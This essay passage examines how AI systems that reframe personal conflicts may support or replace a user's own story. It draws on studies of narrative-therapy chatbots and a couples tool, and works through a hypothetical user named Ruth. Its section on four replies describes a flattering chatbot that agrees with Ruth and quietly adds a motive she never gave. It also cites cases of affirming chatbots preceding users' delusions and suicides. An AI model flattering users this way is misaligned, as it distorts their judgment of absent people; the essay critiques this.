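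Yang and colleagues found that people thought of the AI in three ways, and some saw it as a mirror. One woman writing about a past relationship said that the AI had given her the word "beneficial", and that she had never thought of the relationship that way before. Similarly, Jackie said after playing Theresa that she hadn't realized she had said anything good about Alan until Monk reframed it. A mirror doesn't usually supply new words, so people may call a text a mirror when they like what it adds.

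The AI could also come across as a second, more positive version of the writer, which encouraged some participants and annoyed others. Even the woman who had welcomed the word "beneficial" objected to solutions written as sentences beginning with "I", and asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Another participant, who had wanted to record her worry up to the last moment, complained that the rewrite "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Others treated the text as advice from an outsider, and some of them thought little of it. A man whose visa status kept him from visiting his family called the suggestion that he could find ways to stay connected "empty talk".

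One participant felt that the AI was putting words in their mouth, but would have accepted the same kind of suggestion if it had clearly come from someone else. Changing "I can see this as a chance to grow" to "You might see this as a chance to grow" keeps the suggestion but makes it clearer whose it is. With a human mediator, this is already clear. When Monk told Theresa it was "not too late", she could at least hear that the sentence came from him.

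Participants could edit the rewritten text, and their edits made its claims more tentative and corrected mistakes. But they filled in the questionnaire before editing, so the study measured how it feels to receive a finished rewrite and can't show whether editing restores people's sense of ownership. The participants were also writing about stress in general, and the people they mentioned never saw the texts.

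### A narrative therapist built from prompts

*Reframe Your Life Story* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interactive Narrative Therapist (INT), a system built on GPT-4o that follows narrative therapy directly. INT works through four stages: building trust, externalizing the problem, re-authoring the person's story and reconnecting the person with important relationships. Before each reply, it selects a stage and a depth of reflection that seem to suit the client. It then retrieves five similar responses by expert therapists and uses them as models for its own.

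The researchers tested INT on 260 clients simulated by GPT-4o and on 230 people. In the main human test, 20 people talked to each system for at least half an hour about a personal problem. They rated INT 3.42 out of 5 for helping to uncover an alternative story, while none of the ordinary models scored above 2.56. INT did no better than plain GPT-4o on reassurance. This is a fairly good result for the design, since ordinary models mainly comforted people.

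The more original part of the work is the measure of "innovative moments", which comes from research on human psychotherapy. An innovative moment is something a client says that departs from the problem story. Two researchers trained in the method looked for three kinds, namely actions, reflections and protests, at an early level (getting some distance from the problem) and an advanced one (describing a change in oneself). The score for each kind is

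$$\text{salience} = \frac{\text{client's words that express this kind of moment}}{\text{all words in the conversation}}$$

The total was 29.7% for INT and 21.9% for GPT-4o, and INT's score for advanced moments was nearly double.

The denominator includes the therapist's words, so a system can raise its score by writing less. In a follow-up with 30 people, INT's replies averaged 66 words and GPT-4o's 113, while people wrote slightly more to INT than to GPT-4o. At those lengths, clients contributed about 37% of the words with INT and 22% with GPT-4o. That difference could account for the whole gain in the total and most of the gain in advanced moments, even if clients' own speech were no more innovative. Giving clients more of the conversation is a merit, but it doesn't show that their stories changed.

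The measure also doesn't test whether the new story is the client's own. If Theresa's session had been in the data, her agreement that it was not too late for Alan would presumably have counted as progress, even though the phrase was Monk's. Feng and colleagues found that several ordinary models scored highly with simulated clients, up to 42%, and they suspect that those clients were too compliant. To distinguish a client's own ideas from those the client only agreed with, someone would have to trace each new idea back to whoever introduced it, as Winslade's transcript of Theresa's session makes possible.

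The measure could also count the conflict story as progress if it were used in a dispute. One of the researchers' examples of an early protest is a client who says, "Parents should love their children, not constantly judge them." That may well be progress in therapy for someone crushed by their parents' expectations, but it could equally be the conflict story in a quarrel with those parents.

### Ten couples and their old arguments

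ASIDE (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a system for couples, is the closest of these to mediation because both people take part. The study began with interviews with people who had used AI after an argument by text. One said that when each partner consults an AI alone, the AIs do the analyzing and the couple never get to understand each other. She said her partner's AI, which had been given only his side, kept exaggerating the conflict.

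ASIDE shows the couple's argument as a scene with two small pixel-art figures. It uses their actual messages word for word, and nobody can change them. A thought bubble above each figure shows the AI's guess at what that person was feeling. Each partner first corrects the guesses about their own feelings, then the guesses about the other's, without seeing what the other is doing. They watch the scene together only after both have finished. Cards then show where one person's reading differed from what the other had confirmed. On one card, Amber had felt vulnerable while Blake thought she was trying to hurt him.

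This is a sensible answer to the problem of Ann and Ben's $2,000. The record limits what either partner can claim happened, while each partner decides how their own feelings are described. But the AI still influences the story. For longer arguments, it selects which moments to show, usually 5 to 12, and favors escalations, misunderstandings and failed attempts to calm things down. The couple can't alter the messages or choose which ones make up the plot. One participant felt that "the tone came out heavier than what we actually said".

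Ten couples, mostly in their early twenties, each revisited an argument that was more than a week old. The researchers excluded relationships with partner violence. Participants made 142 decisions about the AI's guesses at their own feelings, accepting 65%, changing 30% and rejecting 6%. They made 120 decisions about its guesses at their partner's feelings and accepted 69%.

The edits show people overruling the AI, which makes them the most direct evidence of authorship in any of these studies. One woman revised nine of the AI's guesses about her. She replaced a grievance with "Hurry up and say you care about me", and explained that she had been saying the opposite of what she meant during the argument. She also learned that her partner had meant a short pause when he suggested they cool down for a bit, while she had expected a long silence. Some participants found a wrong guess more helpful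 than a blank page would have been. One said that people may not know the right answer, "but they know very clearly what is wrong".

The acceptances are harder to interpret. A person who accepts a guess may recognize their own feeling, or may settle for a plausible sentence the AI offers. The risk is greater with guesses about a partner's feelings, which people can't check against their own memory, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the AI's first guess may anchor how people see those feelings. Researchers could test this by including a few deliberately wrong guesses and counting how many people accept them.

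After the session, participants reported more concern for their partner and more confidence that they understood the partner's perspective. There was no control group, so an hour of structured attention to the argument alone might have had as much effect. Participants may also have become more confident without becoming more accurate. ASIDE records both what each person confirmed feeling and what their partner thought they felt, so the researchers could have checked whether partners judged each other's feelings more accurately than the AI had, but they don't report that comparison.

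One participant said that she and her partner still needed to discuss the argument after the session, but another felt that a third party had intruded on something private. ASIDE also needs two willing people. One woman the researchers interviewed while designing it said that consulting an AI alone made her feel like "the only one putting in effort", but ASIDE couldn't help her if her partner still refused.

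## Whether an AI's reframing supports the user's agency or replaces the user's story

People who can't get the other side to take part may turn to an ordinary chatbot. Suppose a woman called Ruth types this:

> My brother has abandoned me to take care of Mom. He moved to Denver three years ago. He calls every Sunday and asks how she is, as if that helps. I've cut back to three days a week at work and I can't do this forever.

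An AI might tell Ruth that her brother hasn't abandoned her, that he can't bear to watch their mother decline, and that the Sunday calls are his way of staying close. Ruth might be glad to have another way of seeing him, but she might also lose a legitimate grievance. *Encountering Generative AI* (2025), a paper on young adults who use chatbots, treats "interpretive authority", roughly a person's say over what her own experience means, as part of what makes up a self. One could argue that replies like this one take that authority from Ruth, or that they help her use it.

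### The argument that the AI replaces her story

1. The words and plot of an account partly make it the account it is.
2. An AI that reframes a conflict supplies some of the words and some of the plot.
3. Users tend to adopt what the AI supplies.
4. Someone who adopts an account without judging it is not its author.
5. So the AI tends to replace the user's story with one that isn't hers.

The first premise is true as long as it keeps the word "partly", because some facts, such as how often Ruth's brother has visited, don't depend on anyone's wording. "He abandoned me" and "he moved to Denver" fit the same facts, but only the first accuses him. The choice also affects whether Ruth sees herself as a sister whose brother let her down or as one who has been too hard on him. *The Intercepted Self* (2025), a philosophical paper on generative AI, calls the innermost of the three areas in which AI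 may affect a person "the sphere of self-relating", and it discusses companionship chatbots there. Ruth is using an ordinary chatbot to ask about her brother, but she also gets an account of herself.

The second premise holds better for some replies than for others. The reply about Denver supplies a motive and a new meaning for the phone calls, which together make up most of a plot. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on people and computers, gives a similar example, in which an AI helps with an application essay and links the applicant's past into a career story they don't recognize. That applicant is in a fairly good position, because people can reject a story they don't recognize.

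The fourth premise doesn't follow from the third, because people can adopt an account after judging it. The argument holds only if users adopt what the AI supplies *without* judging it, and the evidence for that is mixed. The graduate students sensed that their rewritten stories were no longer quite theirs, while people who talked to a chatbot that sided with them became more certain they were right. Unexamined adoption seems most likely when the AI's account is a flattering version of the user's own.

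In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) suggests why users may not judge an AI's reframing. People talk to a chatbot almost as if it were another person, yet trust its answers as they would those of an impartial instrument. She fears this will lead to what Eleanor Byrne calls *narrative deference*, in which one person takes authority over an experience central to another's life story. Deference can make sense when illness or trauma has damaged someone's memory and a relative was there. Ruth remembers the last three years very well but doesn't know why her brother stays away. The AI has no information about his reasons either, so she gains nothing by deferring to it.

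The fourth premise is too strict. Ruth may have picked up the word "abandoned" from an aunt and never thought about it. If that disqualified her as an author, the story she typed was never hers, and the AI only replaced the aunt's. It makes more sense to say that authorship comes in degrees and can develop over time. Ruth might repeat the AI's explanation to a friend on Monday, then realize while talking to her brother on Sunday that she doesn't believe it. So the argument describes a real danger, but only for accounts that a user adopts and never tests.

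### The argument that the AI supports her agency

1. Nobody composes their story from nothing.
2. The user may be stuck in a stock plot.
3. A second account widens her choice.
4. So an AI that offers a second account supports her agency.

Few readers of the narrative mediators will deny the first premise, that everyone borrows some of their story from other people, but some sources are better than others. Osler, drawing on the philosopher Regina Fabry, adds that people often work out their stories of themselves in conversation, and that the other person can act as a check. Osler's sister would agree that Osler is a bossy older sister but might doubt a claim that she is a quiet one, because they grew up together. A chatbot has only Ruth's four sentences to check her story against.

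Ruth may well be stuck in a stock plot. The devoted daughter and the selfish son are familiar characters, and they leave no obvious place for details such as the time he offered to pay for a nurse and she said no. The plot may also be true, since plenty of sons do leave the work to a sister. But chatbots use stock plots too. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) analyzes how they activate "masterplots", the story templates that recur throughout a culture, and use them both to affirm users and to isolate them. Its cases include users who developed delusions or killed themselves after long conversations, so it can't show how often this happens to people like Ruth. Still, the man who keeps away because he feels too much is as familiar a character as the selfish son, so the AI may have moved her from one stock plot to another.

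A second account of the conflict gives the user more choice only if she can still consider her first. If the AI begins its reply with "Your brother hasn't abandoned you," it replaces her account with its own, and she still has only one. Her account remains possible if the AI says that he may find the visits painful, think she has everything under control, or not care very much. She still needs a way to choose among these explanations, and the obvious way is to ask her brother.

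The argument also assumes that Ruth chooses whatever she takes from the AI's account. Yang and colleagues cite research in which AI rewrites of negative thoughts reduced bad feelings more than human rewrites did, even when people knew an AI had written them. Ruth could feel much better because of a story she had never assessed, which would be a real benefit to her mood but not to her agency.

*The House with a Million Windows* (2026) responds to this with a piece of interactive fiction. The paper asks whether people who outsource their writing to AI also delegate "the construction of identity". The system draws out a user's personal story, prompts the user to reflect on variations and possible retellings, and then asks for the story again. Retelling it lets the user choose the words again and shows what they have kept. People may just repeat someone else's version right after reading it,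 so a retelling a week later would show more.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because both depend on whether Ruth judges what the AI adds. To do that, she has to see the addition, have something to judge it by, and be able to reject it.

### Four replies to Ruth

An AI could answer her message in any of these ways:

- **Reflection:** "Your brother has left you to take care of your mother. He calls on Sundays, and that doesn't help. You've cut your hours, and you can't keep this up."
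- **Externalizing question:** "What has the caring done to your week, and to how things are between you and your brother?"
- **Reinterpretation:** "Your brother hasn't abandoned you. He can't bear to watch your mother decline, and the Sunday calls are his way of staying close."
- **Agreement:** "He has abandoned you. He walked away, and he calls on Sundays to ease his conscience. You deserve so much better."

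| Reply | Where influence enters | Can Ruth see it? | Can she judge it? | Can she refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Topic, through what it drops | Yes, by rereading her message | Yes | Easily |
| Externalizing question | Topic, vocabulary and plot | She may miss the noun | The effects, yes; the noun, if she notices it | Yes, but answering accepts the noun |
| Reinterpretation | Plot and judgment | Yes, because it contradicts her | No, because she doesn't know his motives | Easily, though a doubt may stay |
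| Agreement | Judgment and plot | Hardly | Not the motive it adds | She has little reason to |

The reflection leaves Ruth most in charge. Her own message is right above it on the screen, so she can compare the two, which she couldn't do with a mediator's spoken summary. But "your brother has left you" reads like a finding in print, whereas a mediator could use tone of voice to show that the accusation is Ruth's. Adding "you feel that" avoids this problem but makes the AI sound as if it doubts her.

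The difficulty with the externalizing question is that the AI chooses the noun that names the problem. By calling it "the caring", the AI blames the workload and leaves out Ruth's brother. Calling it "the unfairness" would bring him back in, and calling it "the resentment" would make the problem Ruth's. She is busy answering the question and may never notice that the AI made a choice. The AI could add one line asking what she would call the problem.

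Ruth will almost certainly notice the reinterpretation. She can type "No, he just doesn't want to," and the AI may drop it, but she won't learn much if it does. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents by the standards of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, because they adapt to what users type without reflecting on their own norms and changing course accordingly. If the AI immediately agrees that her brother is selfish, its agreement is no evidence that he is, whereas a friend would at least have had to weigh what she said before giving way.

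Agreeing with Ruth is the worst response. It adds a motive she never mentioned, "to ease his conscience," while appearing to add nothing. She can't check that motive any better than she can check her brother's grief, and she will probably read it as her own thought. She is least likely to examine this addition, which makes him seem slightly worse than she had said. People who worry about AI replacing users' stories tend to picture the reinterpretation instead, in which a machine tells a woman she is wrong about her brother.

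### What changes when the helper is an AI

Ruth's brother is in the conversation only as she describes him. That would also be true if she complained to a friend, but a friend might have met him. Osler worries that this gives users too much control over chatbots. By choosing what to disclose and how to ask, they can get a chatbot to validate the story they prefer, then mistake its agreement for a second opinion. Ruth may do this unintentionally, leaving out the nurse only because she has forgotten.

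Ruth also hasn't chosen a method. A mediator at least makes an opening statement, though few parties could tell from it which school the mediator follows. A chatbot may reflect, externalize and give advice in three consecutive sentences, and Ruth has no reason to see these as different approaches. In one respect she is better off than a party in mediation, because she can ask for another approach, or for the best case her brother could make, at any hour without offending anybody. Osler also cites evidence that some people would rather tell a chatbot than a person about something embarrassing. But Ruth can ask for an alternative only if she knows there is one. The AI could begin by asking whether she wants to vent, think the conflict through or plan what to say on Sunday.

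The biggest difference is that one AI system talks to a very large number of people. A mediator who is partial to absent fathers affects only the families she works with, but a model that tends to explain distant brothers by hidden grief will offer that explanation to everyone who writes in about one. Even if each person judged it freely, fewer kinds of story about brothers would circulate. Osler expects the bias to follow a pattern, because models learn from text full of prejudice about gender and race, and may nudge people toward what the dominant culture expects of them. Ruth might hear that caring for a parent can be deeply meaningful, while a son with the same complaint might get a list of home-care agencies.

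Her brother may be using the same system. He tells it that his sister has shut him out of their mother's care, and the AI agrees with him too. Both then come to the Sunday call more practised at telling their own side.

Scale also makes bias easier to test for. Researchers can send a model Ruth's message and her brother's a thousand times, swap the sexes, and count the differences in its replies, which they couldn't do with a human mediator and a real family. If they find a bias, the developer can correct it for all users at once.

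### Coaching one side of a conflict

The closest human practice is narrative conflict coaching, which Winslade and Ashley Pangborn described in 2015. A coach talks with one party, either before a mediation or because the other party won't come. The coach helps the client work out how she wants to conduct herself in the conflict. Winslade and Pangborn say the goal is not, strictly speaking, to resolve it, since that would take both people. This approach suits Ruth rather well, because she can decide what to ask for on Sunday without knowing why her brother left.

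The coaching follows much the same course as narrative mediation. While exploring the conflict story, the coach asks the client what happened, what it shows about her own beliefs and desires, and what she *guesses* the other person's to be. In coaching, Ruth would make the guess herself, and both she and the coach would know it was a guess. An AI that announces that her brother can't bear to watch his mother decline has made the guess for her and presented it as fact. It could have written, "I can't tell from this why he stays away. What do you think the Sunday calls are for? Have you asked him for anything specific?" These questions still steer the topic, and the word "specific" hints that she may not have. But Ruth can see how they are steering her, and she knows the answer to the last one.

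Winslade and Pangborn draw on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze's idea that events come before identities. People usually explain what someone did by the type of person he is, and then notice only what fits the type. A coach who starts with events would ask Ruth when her brother last came and what they said to each other when he moved. Perhaps she told him she would manage, or he promised to come every month. These questions are a good place to start because the answers could help either of them.

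Another idea they borrow from Deleuze would suit Ruth less. They want clients to look at the conflict over a longer stretch of time, so that events which had gripped them may come to seem trivial. That is good advice for someone upset by a rude email, but Ruth has lost two days' pay a week, and that loss shouldn't start to seem trivial because someone has asked her to take the long view.

Winslade and Pangborn also acknowledge the complaint that work on the self can turn into self-absorption, and answer that people form themselves properly only by becoming accountable to others. But a conversation with one party doesn't create that accountability. Ruth's brother can hold her to account only when she calls him, so a coach or an AI does well to leave her with something to ask him.

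### Three harder messages

Suppose Ruth loses patience and writes, "Just tell me. Did he abandon me or not?" Reflecting her question back to her would be maddening. The AI should tell her that a weekly phone call is obviously not half the work. The rest of the answer depends on whether she ever asked her brother for help, which she knows, and on his reasons, which she doesn't. The AI can give her a conditional answer: if she asked and he refused without a good reason, most people would say he had abandoned her. It's fine for the AI to offer a view because Ruth wants a verdict, but her wanting one doesn't provide any new information about her brother.

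This kind of answer may feel less helpful than a firm one. Yuan and colleagues observe that people often feel helped when they get a coherent account and a next step, even when the facts don't support the account. Osler, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a similar trap in which the pleasant feeling of having understood something encourages people to stop inquiring, whether or not they have understood it. She applies this to fitness trackers, but a neat explanation of a brother's behavior could likewise stop a user from calling him to find out more.

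Suppose Ruth writes that she has stopped handing her mother the phone on Sundays. "Mom cries for him, but he has to learn." The story is entirely Ruth's, and she has plainly thought about it, so neither argument about agency gives a reason to object. Osler gives the example of a cruel person whose self-narrative has gone astray because they think of themselves as self-sacrificing. Ruth is a harder case because she *has* sacrificed a great deal. The AI should tell her that her mother is the one being hurt by this lesson, and that she should give her mother the phone. This is about as directive as a reply can be, and the reason for it is her mother's interest, not Ruth's agency. Ruth reported the crying herself, so there isn't much doubt about the facts. The AI needn't take back anything about her brother, who may have let her down badly.

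In a third version, Ruth writes that her brother has been taking money out of their mother's account. She has seen the statements, but when she asked him about them, he said she was tired and imagining things. An externalizing question about what money has done to the two of them would be awful here, and so would a kind suggestion that he may have had his reasons. Her brother is undermining her confidence that she can give a reliable account of her own life, which Fabry calls *narrative gaslighting*. Osler thinks this can happen even without a person doing it. She imagines someone who doubts her own memory of an abusive relationship because the photos on her phone make it look loving and caring. A chatbot that softened Ruth's account could do the same, even if its designers meant well. The chatbot should keep her brother as the subject of the verb when it retells her account, and turn to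 practical matters, such as copying the statements, calling the bank and finding out who has legal authority over the account. It can do this without deciding that he is guilty, because the bank can look into it.

An AI often can't tell which of these Ruths it is talking to, because any of them might begin with "My brother has abandoned me." The safest habit is to start by keeping the user's own words for what someone did, and to ask about events before suggesting motives. If Ruth is exaggerating, she only has to answer one more question, whereas changing her words when she isn't could do her much more harm.

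### What OpenAI says it wants

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now rests on five values. One is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are care, human agency, minimizing harm, and being honest and transparent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". That description would also fit what Bush and Folger call an empowerment shift.

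Faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, is harder to apply to Ruth. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, explains it as understanding what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. Ruth gave no instruction, and she may want comfort, a verdict or a plan. An AI that picks one without asking is making the same kind of guess about her as the reinterpretation contains about her brother.

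OpenAI recognizes part of this problem in its new Model Spec. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines agency by substituting its own judgment. The model may point out that a user could later regret an angry email, or that a harder choice might serve her "deeper commitments", but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection "as a decision the user has already made". This is very close to the transformative rule against replacing a party's deliberation, but more permissive than transformative practice, since Bush would want to know who brought up the deeper commitments. OpenAI's position is roughly the compromise of raising a question and then accepting the answer.

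The passage is about what the user wants, but most of the influence in the four replies concerns what happened and why. Other parts of the Spec are more relevant to that. Models should be truthful about what they are uncertain of, which counts against the reinterpretation. They should also approach questions objectively unless someone asks them to take a perspective, and they shouldn't infer that wish from what they think people want to hear. This counts against the agreement, unless Ruth has asked the AI to take her side tonight. If she has, she at least knows she is getting a one-sided answer, though people who know about a chatbot's bias can still be swayed by it. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected, so her brother and mother get some protection even though they aren't there to ask for it.

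Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do when the values conflict, as they often will. The angry email example supports this, because nearly everyone has regretted sending one. It would have been more useful to know what OpenAI wants when Ruth has drafted a calm message telling her brother she is finished with him. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so the Spec is evidence of what the company is aiming for, not of how its models would respond to Ruth.

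The new guidance on using past conversations and memories could work against Ruth. Mowshowitz summarizes it as asking the model to work the information in "silently or naturally" where possible. That is harmless when the information is that she prefers short answers. But suppose she wrote last winter that her brother had paid for their mother's stairlift. Osler reports Anna Bortolan's suggestion that stored records can help people with depression hold on to a fuller sense of who they are, and adds that records can tie people to a story they are trying to leave. The record of the stairlift could do either for Ruth. If the AI silently goes easier on her brother because of it, she can't see why the reply has changed. If it writes, "In January you told me he paid for the stairlift," she can say that it was good of him, or that he sent the money so he wouldn't have to come.
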